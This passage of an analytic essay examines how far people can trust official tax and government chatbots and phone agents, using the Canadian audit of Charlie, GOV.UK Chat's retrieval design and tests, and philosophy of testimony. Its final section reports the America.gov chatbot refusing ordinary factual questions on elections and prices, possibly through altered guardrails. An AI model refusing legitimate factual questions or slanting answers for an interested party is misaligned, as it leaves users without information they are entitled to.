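C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* questions out of *n*.

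A 95% interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably consistent with the actual result. Charlie's interval runs from about 4% to about 78%. If *p* were about 78%, Charlie would score two or lower only 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 4%, a score of two or higher would be equally rare. For the other tools, which scored five out of six, the interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Devaney's nine conversations also leave a wide range, since eight acceptable answers out of nine would fit any rate from about 52% to nearly 100%.

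So the audit is consistent with the agency's older figure of 70% for Charlie, since a chatbot with that accuracy would get two or fewer of the six questions right about 7% of the time. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would do this badly only about once in 800 tests. The result therefore shows that Charlie was not excellent at questions like these, but six questions are far too few to measure how bad it was.

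Six questions were also too few to show that the other tools were better than Charlie. The auditors asked both the same questions, so the other tools must have correctly answered at least three that Charlie got wrong. If Charlie and the other tools were equally good, each question that only one side got right would be like a coin toss, and three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The other tools may well have been better, but this test is weak evidence for it.

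### Which questions to count

This arithmetic assumes that the auditors drew their questions at random from those people actually ask. Instead, they took two from each of three areas, which probably lowered Charlie's score. When a member of Parliament asked why the government's specialised tool had done worse than tools anyone could use, Auditor General Karen Hogan replied that Charlie contained only general information on personal income tax and so had trouble with business questions (*Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, openparliament.ca).

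If Charlie failed both business questions, it got two of the other four right. If its designers had also left out benefits, both correct answers could have been on personal tax. Charlie still let down business owners who asked it for help, but someone with a question about her own income tax learns very little from the score. It would also help her to know whether Charlie gave false answers or failed to answer.

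The choice of questions also affects the staff's figures. The simple average of their three scores in the auditors' calls is 42%. But agents answered far more calls about individual taxes, their worst area, than about anything else. Weighting the scores by the number of calls answered in each area lowers the average to about 29%, assuming that general questions are spread across the areas in the same way as calls.

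Account questions, which make up about 80% of the calls agents answer, raise the average. If agents are right on 93% of account questions about individual taxes and 17% of general ones, their overall accuracy is about 78%. At the same hearing, the Conservative member Gérard Deltell claimed that callers who got through heard wrong information four times out of five. That is roughly right for general questions about individual taxes but far too high for calls as a whole.

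### The agency's own marks

The agency accepted the audit's findings but described 167 calls as a small sample. It also described all of them as general inquiries from individuals, although the auditors had spread them over three areas, so the sample behind the 17% figure was even smaller. If about 50 calls concerned individual taxes, the 95% interval would run from roughly 8% to 30%. Even 30% accuracy would be very poor, so the sample size is a weak defence.

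A better objection is that the auditors asked only a few different questions. Repeating a hard question many times shows only how agents handle that question. The general questions in the recorded calls were presumably easier on average, because some callers only wanted contact details for another part of the agency. That may be why agents scored 50% on them. But only about a fifth of calls are general, so the 50% probably comes from around ten calls and could easily be off by 30 points.

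In 2026 the agency published much higher accuracy scores. Its *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* reports that agents were accurate in 94% of 42,062 evaluations of general calls. With that many evaluations, sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point.

However, a large sample does not correct for lenient marking. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada had rechecked 51 of the agency's earlier evaluations. The agency had rated all the business calls in that group accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator marked a call accurate after assessing only one of the agent's responses, and the others were wrong.

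Agents may have improved since the audit, and ordinary callers may ask easier questions than auditors do. Neither seems likely to explain the whole gap between 17% and 94%. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent's answer to a general tax question should probably expect accuracy well below the agency's figure, but it is hard to say how far below.

### Zagzebski's comparison

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski offers a test for how accurate a source must be. She adapts it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a political authority is legitimate when people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. In Zagzebski's version, a person is justified in taking a belief on authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error that way than by working it out herself.

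This sets no fixed level of accuracy. Whether a source is mediocre or excellent, it is good enough if the user would do worse alone and not if she would do better.

A simple model shows the appeal of Zagzebski's view that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *s*, a user working alone does so with probability *u*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the chatbot is

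*s*(1 − *u*) / (*s*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* at 90% and *u* at 60%, this is about 86%. When they disagree, the chatbot is more likely to be right whenever *s* is greater than *u*, so a user who always trusts her own answer will be wrong more often than one who defers to the chatbot. The model stops applying when she knows something particular about the case. If she notices that the chatbot's answer gives last year's deadline, her chance of being right on that point is much better than 60%.

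The comparison is hard to apply to the Canadian figures because accuracy varies with the type of question. Suppose a woman could answer 40% of general questions about individual taxes by reading the agency's website. She should phone if she goes by the rough 78% for all individual tax calls, but keep reading if she goes by the auditors' 17%. The 17% is the relevant figure because it covers questions like hers.

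The comparison is inconclusive for the old Charlie, because its interval of 4% to 78% includes 40% and almost any other figure she might reasonably give for her own ability.

Zagzebski's condition also depends on the user's judgment, which can be careful and still mistaken. Since 2019 the agency had reported accuracy rates of over 87% for its calls. A caller in early 2025 who looked this up and decided to defer to the agency would have met the condition. If she had then asked a general question about her own taxes, she would probably have come away with a false belief. Zagzebski can accept this, because justified beliefs are sometimes false. But much of the responsibility for the caller's mistake then lies with whoever published the figure.

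A source can be more accurate than the user and still not be accurate enough to act on. An agent who is right 60% of the time is more reliable than a taxpayer who is right 40% of the time, but if several thousand dollars depend on the answer, the taxpayer may do better to pay an accountant or leave the claim out. Canadian law reduces the risk a little. According to the Canada Revenue Agency, officials can cancel penalties and interest that result from the agency's wrong information, but they decide case by case and taxpayers still owe the tax.

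### The evidence a novice can get

To apply Zagzebski's test, a person has to estimate how reliable the source is. Alvin Goldman considers how a novice could do this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines someone who hears two experts disagree and cannot assess the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

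A user of an official channel usually hears only one answer, so she has no rival arguments to compare. She can ask an agent or a chatbot for reasons, but she may be unable to tell good ones from bad. Goldman suggests that a novice can sometimes judge experts by indirect signs, such as which one deals better with objections. That is risky with a language model, which can reply smoothly to an objection even when its original answer was wrong.

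She can easily get a second opinion from another AI tool. Goldman points out that a second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is at least partly independent of the first, so a disciple who repeats everything his teacher believes adds none. The agency's chatbot uses the government's web pages, and other AI tools probably rely heavily on the same pages for Canadian tax. Agreement between two tools is therefore some evidence that neither has misread the page, but almost none that the page is correct.

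Some of the Canada Revenue Agency's interests are visible. It wants people to use the chatbot so that its phone lines are free for harder cases, which gives it a reason to promote the tool even if the answers are mediocre. In its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), the agency promises that digital tools will help people find "reliable answers in minutes". In the same document, it cites the Auditor General's finding that answers about personal accounts were highly accurate, but leaves out the 17% figure.

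Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust the expert. A novice can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day without understanding how astronomers predict it. Tax advice is harder to check afterwards. Someone who claims too much may hear about it from the agency years later, and someone who never claims a benefit because of a wrong answer may never find out. Users who judge the source by their own experience will therefore think it more accurate than it is.

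The remaining item on Goldman's list is appraisal by qualified judges, which ordinary users can get free because the Auditor General publishes it. An audit can also give users the track record they could not collect themselves. Appraisal is the most useful item on the list for them, but it goes out of date. The only independent government score for Charlie is for a system that the agency replaced within weeks of the report.

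P. D. Magnus is more pessimistic about chatbots. In *On Trusting Chatbots*, he argues that the ways people ordinarily decide whether to believe a source don't work for language models. People consider who is speaking, whether the source sounds knowledgeable and whether the claim is plausible. They also test the source on topics they already know and compare it with other sources. But a language model produces confident, plausible prose whether it is right or wrong. Testing it on a familiar topic is also a poor guide to its accuracy on the next one, because its mistakes don't follow the pattern of a person who knows one field and not another.

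Magnus's argument seems right about a user alone with a chat window. She at least knows which institution is responsible for an official channel's answers, but not how accurate they are. The scripted Charlie was easier to judge in one respect, since one person's check of a scripted answer applied to everyone who would receive it.

The argument has less force against an auditor who marks a random sample of the chatbot's real answers. The auditor does not have to judge the chatbot by its manner, or assume that it will be good at tax credits because it was good at deadlines. The sample will cover both topics in roughly the proportions people ask about them. The audit therefore gives a user a sound estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on a typical question. If the sample is large enough to give separate figures by topic, she also gets something close to an estimate for her own question.

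### Trusting the people on the phone

Agents on the agency's general enquiry lines got most of the auditors' individual tax questions wrong. Many critics of official chatbots nevertheless assume that a human official is the safe alternative. The agency's chat page advises users to consult "human professionals" before acting on the chatbot's information. Adegboyega Ojo, an expert on AI governance at Carleton University, told CFJC Today that AI should answer routine questions and pass complex ones to specialists, which is sensible if the specialists are good.

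Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in digital technologies, drew the opposite lesson in the same article, arguing that the agency should find out why its staff make mistakes before it relies on AI. The audit's findings may partly explain those mistakes. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and finishing calls quickly made up 45%. The agency reported spending more than 130,000 hours evaluating calls in 2024–25, which led to only about 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. In one case, an evaluator identified a wrong answer, but nobody corrected it with the caller.

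Callers had only some of the safeguards that make it reasonable to trust an official blindly. The agency's evaluators could find at least some mistakes because they had recordings, but agents lost little by making mistakes and could lose more by running late. The agency has promised that by September 2026 it will complete a review that gives accuracy more weight.

People's default trust in officials therefore needs to be justified too, and it is easier to justify for some questions than for others. An agent who tells a caller the status of her application is reading it from a screen, and the auditors found such answers highly accurate for individuals. To answer a general question, the agent has to find the right rule and apply it, often while the caller waits on hold. Callers have no obvious reason to trust one kind of answer more than the other, because the same agent gives both in the same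 tone.

Non-reductionists would say that a caller who didn't know how often agents gave wrong answers was entitled to believe the agent. Lackey's view also requires the speaker to be reliable. On that view, a caller who got one of the few correct answers to the auditors' individual tax questions probably didn't know it was correct, even though it came from a trained official. She was lucky in much the same way as a landlord who got the right answer about housing vouchers from MyCity.

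These results don't establish that the new chatbot is more accurate than the staff. Its 90% comes from the agency's own pre-release tests and the staff's 17% from the auditors' calls, so different people marked answers to different questions. A fair test would put the same questions to both and have the same people mark the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. If one was right 80% of the time and the other 90%, about 200 questions to each would give testers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The auditors made nearly that many calls to the staff but asked Charlie only six questions.

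Until someone runs such a test, a person who has read the audit has reason to doubt what an agent tells her about a general tax rule, and the chatbot's warning gives her reason to doubt its answers too. She could reasonably ask the agent or the chatbot which page the answer comes from, and then read that page.

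## How support passes from a published page to a generated answer: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat links its answers to the pages behind them, so users can see where an answer comes from. Many will probably read only the answer, and the usual case for believing it is that government departments wrote the pages it draws on. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), a post about the app's first year, makes this case, saying that Chat, unlike its commercial rivals, draws only on GOV.UK, "so you know the information is up to date" and comes from a source that people trust.

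Using the word "so" assumes *warrant transfer*, the passing of support for a claim from its source, through intermediaries, to the person who is told. A clerk who reads a rule aloud from an official page passes on that support almost intact, but GOV.UK Chat writes new text. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes a tool that "re-articulates" existing content and can combine information from several pages. Whether the answer keeps the pages' support depends on how the system works.

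### From the question to the answer

GOV.UK Chat uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. The model does not need to have learned the rules in training, so when a rule changes, the institution can update the documents without changing the model. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an engineering post published the day after the official launch, explains the steps.

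The GOV.UK Chat team prepares an index of pages before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the team uses information about each one, such as its document type, to favour authoritative, current guidance and leave out pages likely to contain personal data. It then splits the remaining pages into sections and keeps the headings attached, so that a sentence about an income limit stays with the name of its scheme. In October 2025 DSIT said the index held roughly 100,000 pages, split into 700,000 sections. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index.

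The system first checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A language model then sorts questions by what the user seems to want. The system returns greetings, suggests where else to go when a user requests advice, and may ask a question back when the user's question is ambiguous. A separate filter blocks inappropriate requests.

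If GOV.UK guidance can answer the question, the system searches for relevant passages by meaning. Another model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the system finds passages with similar lists. A parent who types "help with nursery fees" can therefore reach a page about Tax-Free Childcare that never mentions nursery fees. The system then reorders the results using weights the team has given to different types of document.

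One of Anthropic's Claude models writes the answer. It receives the selected passages with their headings, and instructions to use only this guidance, write in GOV.UK style and cite the pages it uses. If the passages cover only part of the question, it is supposed to give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance. A further language-model check covers the draft's tone and quality, and whether it gives advice, which the tool is not meant to do. The user sees the answer, with its links, only if the draft passes this check.

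No official reads the answer before the user does. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT says only that users can see which pages informed the answer and check them. Staff review conversations afterwards, and automatic monitoring flags possible problems for them.

### The pilots and the launch

The Government Digital Service built its first prototype in July 2023 using OpenAI's technology, and tested it on colleagues, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited users. Experts marked a sample of the answers. In January 2024 the Government Digital Service reported that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK, and that the system had sometimes presented false information as fact, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

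Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced the first, which began on the web in November 2024. In that pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. For the second, in October 2025, the team put Chat into a test version of the GOV.UK app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% on its earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest.

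Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, and counted one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content. This was stricter than the test the Canadian auditors used for phone staff, which scored accuracy and completeness separately. Many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of a question, so fewer than one answer in ten may have contained a falsehood. An omission can still cost a parent as much as a falsehood, for example if the answer leaves out the £100,000 income test.

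The published results do not link the 90% to a particular sample. Staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the web pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. If the figure came from a random sample of either size, sampling error would be no more than about two percentage points. The more serious limitation is that the team assessed its own product, partly with language models that may miss the same things as the model that wrote the answers. Although Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that "structured user testing and independent evaluation" were assessing Chat's effectiveness (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the accuracy figures come from the Government Digital Service.

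In the web pilot, Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased a question, so the team changed it to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none. A missing answer usually does less harm than an inaccurate one, as with MyCity's refusals.

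Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers, but the team kept the slower models because they were more accurate.

In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages seem to be based on 45 responses. The results were similar in 2023, when nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the much weaker prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The samples are too small for a firm comparison, but there is no sign in them that satisfaction rises with accuracy. This could be because users who cannot check an answer can be satisfied with a wrong one.

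The team released Chat to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service reported that Chat had performed as well as in the app pilot. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, though they had to opt in to use Chat.

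In early November 2026, the government's guidance page *Download the GOV.UK app* still described Chat as "experimental" and the app as a beta version. In March, the team had planned to start testing ways of adding Chat to the GOV.UK website later that year.

### Burge's comparison with memory

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) gives the most favourable account of how an intermediary can pass support on. Burge starts with a person working through a long proof. At line 40 she uses line 12, which she proved an hour ago, without adding a premise such as "I remember proving line 12, and my memory is good." Memory preserves both line 12 and her right to rely on it. If her reasoning for line 12 was sound, her support for it is as good as it was an hour ago, but remembering the line does not repair flawed reasoning.

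Burge thinks accepting another person's word can work in much the same way. The hearer does not need an argument that the speaker is reliable, just as the mathematician does not need one about her memory. But whether the hearer comes to know what she is told depends partly on the support the speaker had for it.

On this view, a good intermediary passes on support unchanged. If GOV.UK Chat works like memory, a parent who reads its answer has whatever support HM Revenue and Customs had when it published the page, and she doesn't need to understand how language models work to benefit from it. A machine's involvement need not be an obstacle in itself. Burge later argued that mathematicians can rely on computer proofs in a similar way.

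But the comparison works only if the content stays the same. Suppose line 12 was about even numbers and the mathematician remembers it as a claim about all numbers. Her proof, however good, does not support what she now believes. She can't easily notice the error, because a slightly wrong memory feels just like a right one. A parent is in the same position if they read "working parents can get 30 free hours" when the wording on the page is "working parents who each expect to earn no more than £100,000".

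### Lackey's counterexamples

Jennifer Lackey argues that testimony can give listeners knowledge the speaker lacks. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes a schoolteacher who believes in creationism but thinks it her duty to teach evolution. The teacher tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to learn this from her, although she does not know it herself because she does not believe it.

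Defenders of Burge's picture can reply that biologists know what the teacher teaches, and that their knowledge reaches the pupils through the teacher. Lackey answers with a stranger case. A woman has a brain injury that makes her lie about the animals she sees. Her surgeon cannot cure the lying, so he gives her a matching fault in perception. When a deer runs past, she takes it for a horse and, meaning to lie, reports a deer. Her reports are consistently true, even though she always believes something false. Lackey thinks people can gain knowledge from these reports, although the woman lacks that knowledge herself. Readers may reasonably feel less sure about this case than about the teacher.

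Lackey also argues that a speaker can know something and tell a hearer without the hearer coming to know it. For example, someone might see an event and report it truthfully, but he would have made the same report if he had seen nothing, because it suits him. He knows what he saw. His hearer's belief is true, but she seems to have been lucky, because his report did not depend on what he saw.

Lackey concludes that learning from a statement depends on whether the statement is reliable, not on what the speaker believes or knows. This helps GOV.UK Chat in one respect, because a parent can learn from it without anyone first deciding whether a language model believes anything about childcare. When Chat correctly restates a single page, its role is roughly that of the creationist teacher, and the department's role is that of the biologists.

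The case of the self-serving witness is more troubling for Chat. A language model is trained on a great deal of text, probably including old government guidance. Suppose the model gives the right income limit because the figure was in its training data, and would have given the same figure even if the department had changed the page yesterday. The department knows the limit, the page is right and the answer matches it, but the answer was not based on the page, so the page's support has not passed to the user.

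The team has tried to prevent this by instructing the model to ignore its training data, according to DSIT. The model may not always follow that instruction. When a reader asked about this in January 2024, a data scientist at the Government Digital Service said only that the system relied "mainly" on the retrieved pages. The models have changed since then and may well follow such instructions better.

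The Government Digital Service measures something close to what Lackey's case requires. One of its six criteria for judging answers is *groundedness*, which is whether an answer strictly follows the retrieved content. Factual accuracy is a separate criterion, because a model can state a rule correctly without drawing on the retrieved page, and an answer that follows an out-of-date page can be wrong. The published 90% is for accuracy, but warrant passes from the page to the answer only if the answer is also grounded.

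An answer might match its page without having come from it. Testers could check this more directly by changing a figure in a private copy of a page, asking about it, and seeing whether the answer changes too. If the system still gave the old figure, they would know that the answer had come from somewhere else.

### What the writing step changes

Chat paraphrases, selects and combines what is on the published pages. Paraphrasing is usually harmless, because people often put rules into their own words in ways the source still supports. The danger is that a small change in wording can remove a qualification or condition. "May be able to claim" can become "can claim", and "if both parents work" can become "working families".

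Shortening a text adds to this risk. Researchers at the Open Data Institute tested general-purpose chatbots on about 22,000 questions of the kind people ask about public services. When they made the models answer more briefly, factual accuracy dropped. They did not test GOV.UK Chat, where the effect may be smaller because Chat gives its model the relevant guidance. But Chat is also supposed to be brief, and official guidance is often long because it contains exceptions that its writers thought necessary.

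In 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that campaigns for people who cannot afford tax advice, tested Chat with common tax questions and found errors in how it selected information. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), published in Tax Adviser, describes the results. Some answers were good. When the group asked whether a person with £5,000 of bank interest had to complete a tax return, Chat's answer included the correct £10,000 threshold and a caveat that other factors might still require a return.

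When the group asked whether giving a house to a sister would incur capital gains tax, Chat said no. British tax law generally treats such a gift as if the house had been sold at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the gain even though she received no money. She might owe nothing if the house had always been her only home. Chat's answer may therefore be true for some people, but it left out the rule that determines which people. An outsider cannot tell whether the search missed the right passage or the model received it and left it out.

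Another question was about someone with a £33,000 pension who had received the winter fuel payment, which better-off pensioners have to repay. Chat's answer began by saying that this person would not have to repay it. But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so £3,000 of rent on top of the pension would change the result. The answer then suggested checking total income and pointed to the right guidance, but LITRG, as the group is known, saw "a real risk" that people would read only the first line.

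Combining pages raises a different problem, because the answer may contain a claim that no official has made. In a post about its plans, the Government Digital Service gives the example of a user who says she has just had a baby and asks what help she can get. Chat's answer is supposed to bring together support from the tax office, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education.

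Here is an invented answer to a similar question: "You can get up to £2 for every £8 you pay into a Tax-Free Childcare account. You can also claim back up to 85% of your childcare costs through Universal Credit." Each sentence follows a page about the scheme it describes, but the word "also" wrongly implies that parents can use both schemes at once. Parents who claim Universal Credit cannot use Tax-Free Childcare. A checker that compared each sentence with its source might miss this mistake.

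In Burge's terms, an answer that combines rules from several pages is more like a new line in a proof than a line the mathematician remembers. Memory can supply the earlier lines, but the mathematician still has to draw the conclusion competently. Similarly, the departments' authority covers the separate rules, but the support for combining them has to come from the system's reliability at that task. The only way to establish that reliability is to test the system on questions that need several pages.

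Chat can avoid this problem for some questions because the government has calculators for childcare costs, maternity pay and stamp duty, in which people have already worked out how the rules fit together. According to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, Chat directs users to these tools. For the mother of a two-year-old, a link to the childcare calculator is probably more useful than a well-written paragraph, provided she enters the right details.

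A generated answer also depends on the user's earlier messages, which have no effect on a published page. Chat uses these messages to interpret the next one, and *About GOV.UK Chat* advises users to clear them before asking about something new because this makes answers more accurate. Two parents could therefore type the same question and get answers of different quality.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in Chat. A department can rewrite a wrong sentence on its page. The Chat team covers hundreds of thousands of pages and has ruled out fixes aimed at particular questions, so it has to change something general, such as the search or the instructions. This is sensible, because a system full of special cases would be hard to maintain, but a user who reports a wrong answer about gifts of houses cannot expect anyone to correct that answer alone.

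### A chain of reliabilities

The chance that an answer is right depends on every step from the page to the screen. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly small failures add up. Suppose the relevant page is right 98% of the time. When it is right, the search finds it 95% of the time, and when the search finds it, the model renders it faithfully 96% of the time. If a failure at any step spoils the answer, the chance of a correct one is

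0.98 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.89.

So three steps that each look good can together give an answer that is wrong about one time in nine. This total is close to the published accuracy figure only because the example's numbers were chosen to match it, and the real rates for each step could be quite different. The example also overstates wrong answers, since a failed search may lead to a refusal instead.

It is too lenient about combined answers. If an answer needs three pages, all three have to be right and the search has to find them all. With the same rates, and assuming that the pages fail independently, the chance falls to

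(0.98 × 0.95)³ × 0.96 ≈ 0.77.

This still assumes that combining three pages is no harder than restating one, which seems unlikely. An average accuracy figure is therefore most likely to overstate Chat's accuracy on the questions that make it most attractive, such as the one about all the help available after a birth.

At 90% accuracy, a parent who asks Chat ten questions over a year should expect about one wrong answer, and she will not know which it is. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice errors probably cluster. Someone who asks ten simple questions about driving licences may get ten right answers, while someone with complicated taxes may get several wrong ones. LITRG found accuracy below 90% in its tests, though it used much smaller samples and asked only about tax.

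The published pages still matter, because if a page is wrong, even a perfect search and a perfectly faithful model will deliver the mistake. An answer can be no better supported than the page it draws on, and each later step can only reduce that support.

### Links and the official name

The links under each answer are supposed to deal with errors in the later steps. Developers first added them to see which pages the system had found. In early tests, users also followed them when they wanted more detail or reassurance. The Government Digital Service then turned the list into a feature called "check this answer", and noted that users treated the linked pages as a mark of credibility.

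In the invented example, about 106 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. In 20 cases the page itself is wrong, in 49 the page is right but the search misses it, and in 37 the search finds the right page but the model distorts it. A user who opens the link and reads carefully should catch the 37 distortions, but she will catch none of the 20 mistakes on the pages. She will catch some of the 49 search failures if she notices that the linked page is about something else, though she may accept a page on a closely related topic. If she catches half of them, careful reading reduces the wrong answers from about 106 to about 45 in every 1,000.

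That is a large improvement, but it depends on her opening the link every time. If she opens one link in five, chosen at random, about 94 wrong answers remain.

People seldom open the links in Google's AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Users of GOV.UK Chat may well open links more often, because the app tells them to check its answers and they often have money at stake. The Government Digital Service analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot, so it may have the data to show whether they do, but its summary of the pilots gives no figure for how often people opened the links.

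Users don't choose which answers to check at random, so they could in principle open few links and still catch most errors if they were good at sensing which answers were wrong. In its 2024 research, the Government Digital Service met users who believed they would spot any inaccuracies, and others who thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Chat's answer about the house shows that neither belief is safe, because the question was clear and nothing in the answer looks suspicious. People who knew enough to doubt it would have had little need to ask.

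The official name makes people less inclined to check. The users in the first trial who discounted the risk of error because of GOV.UK's credibility had good reason to trust its pages, since GOV.UK has earned its reputation. Their mistake was to place the same trust in text that a model had written from those pages. The team's later introductory messages tried to correct this by explaining that AI tools can state false things confidently. Yet the July 2026 post on the app's first year says users can know the information is up to date because the content comes from an official source, which encourages much the same mistake.

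A link can also reassure people who never open it, much as a footnote makes a claim look researched whether or not the source supports it. An essay from the Public Sector Network, an events and training company, argues that an answer with source links is still different from a search, because the service has already selected the information and delivered it in its own voice. The more personal the answer, the more reasonable it is for the user to assume that someone has interpreted the information for her.

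This seems right, and it suggests that links let users check answers to some questions but not others. When an answer restates one rule, such as a deadline or a fee, the user can confirm it on the linked page in a minute. If the answer leaves out an exception, she has to read far enough to find it and then recognise that it applies to her. When an answer combines rules from different pages, even careful reading may not reveal a mistake. A parent who checks the invented answer about childcare could open both links and find that each sentence matches its page. Unless one of the pages includes the rule against using the two schemes together, checking will make her more confident in a wrong answer.

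## When an official chatbot's answers change: America.gov

A link lets a user compare an answer with its source, and an accuracy score indicates roughly how often such answers have been right. Both reflect the channel at one moment. In September 2026 the United States government launched a chatbot that answered some questions in the morning, refused them in the afternoon and answered them again that evening, and the government did not explain the changes.

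### The first two days

President Donald Trump launched America.gov in Washington on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to the federal government. As Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the site is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings and technology to the rest of the government. A White House team called the National Design Studio built it using the language models Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk. Google has confirmed that it took part (Kelly, 2026, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*).

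The chatbot draws its answers from more than 29,000 official sources and links to the pages it uses. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) lists benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility among the subjects people can ask about. They can also upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means. The site describes itself as politically neutral, offers no campaign or party information, and advises users to double-check anything important. From 2027 it is supposed to let people apply for passports and enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

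Trump signed an executive order at the launch. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that the order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. The White House budget office has 90 days, until 28 December, to tell them how. According to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), the order also includes a promise that the AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent.

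Reporters immediately asked the chatbot about claims the President often makes. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives several answers. On the 2020 election, which Trump lost but maintains he won, the chatbot replied that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome. It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent global warming comes largely from human emissions.

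The Associated Press reported that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the reporters asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

As well as questions about elections and trials, the chatbot refused one about grocery prices. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes asking about Trump's claim that grocery prices had fallen a long way. On Tuesday morning the chatbot answered, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. It refused the question that afternoon, but by the evening it was answering such questions again.

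On Wednesday, the chatbot's answers varied. At about 9:15 a.m., Avery Lotz of Axios asked who had won the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to tell her where Barack Obama was born. A colleague in Arkansas got an answer to the election question that included the electoral votes, and another in Florida got different responses depending on how he phrased the question. By the time Lotz (2026) published *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that afternoon, the chatbot was again giving her answers like those from launch day.

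Agence France-Presse also got an answer about election fraud from the chatbot on Tuesday and a refusal on Wednesday (*US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, The Straits Times, 2026). On Wednesday the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden had been the worst ever. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate and reliable information.

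### Possible causes

Nobody outside the government has established why the answers changed. Legum writes that the administration "censored" the chatbot, and the Fortune headline on Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) attributed the refusals to the White House. The timing is suggestive, but neither article cites an instruction, a record or a witness as evidence. Agence France-Presse reported that it was unclear whether anyone had changed the settings.

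David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A model may answer a question about an election one time and refuse it the next because the question is close to the limit of what it treats as too political. Gemini and Grok may set that limit in different places. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought chance could also explain the pattern, but added that the site's guardrails might be steering answers towards what the President or his party wants.

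Chance explains Wednesday's mix of answers and refusals better than it explains how the refusals began. The Associated Press had been getting answers, then got refusals on several subjects within a short time. That looks more like a change to the system, though heavy traffic on launch day could perhaps have caused such a change without anyone deciding to make it. A new instruction would explain Tuesday's refusals well, and stored answers might explain why it affected some users later than others. But the instructions would have to have changed several times to explain why answers returned on Tuesday evening, were missing for some people on Wednesday morning and came back that afternoon.

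Even proof that someone had changed the instructions would not show why. An official who saw the chatbot discussing election fraud may have wanted to protect the President from embarrassment, or may have been applying the site's published neutrality policy. The GSA could have settled much of this by describing the guardrails, but it did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about them.

### Answers that an interested party can alter

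If a waiter calls every dish excellent, his praise of the fish gives diners no reason to believe it is good. The praise might be true, but, like Lackey's self-serving witness, he would have said the same thing even if the fish were bad.

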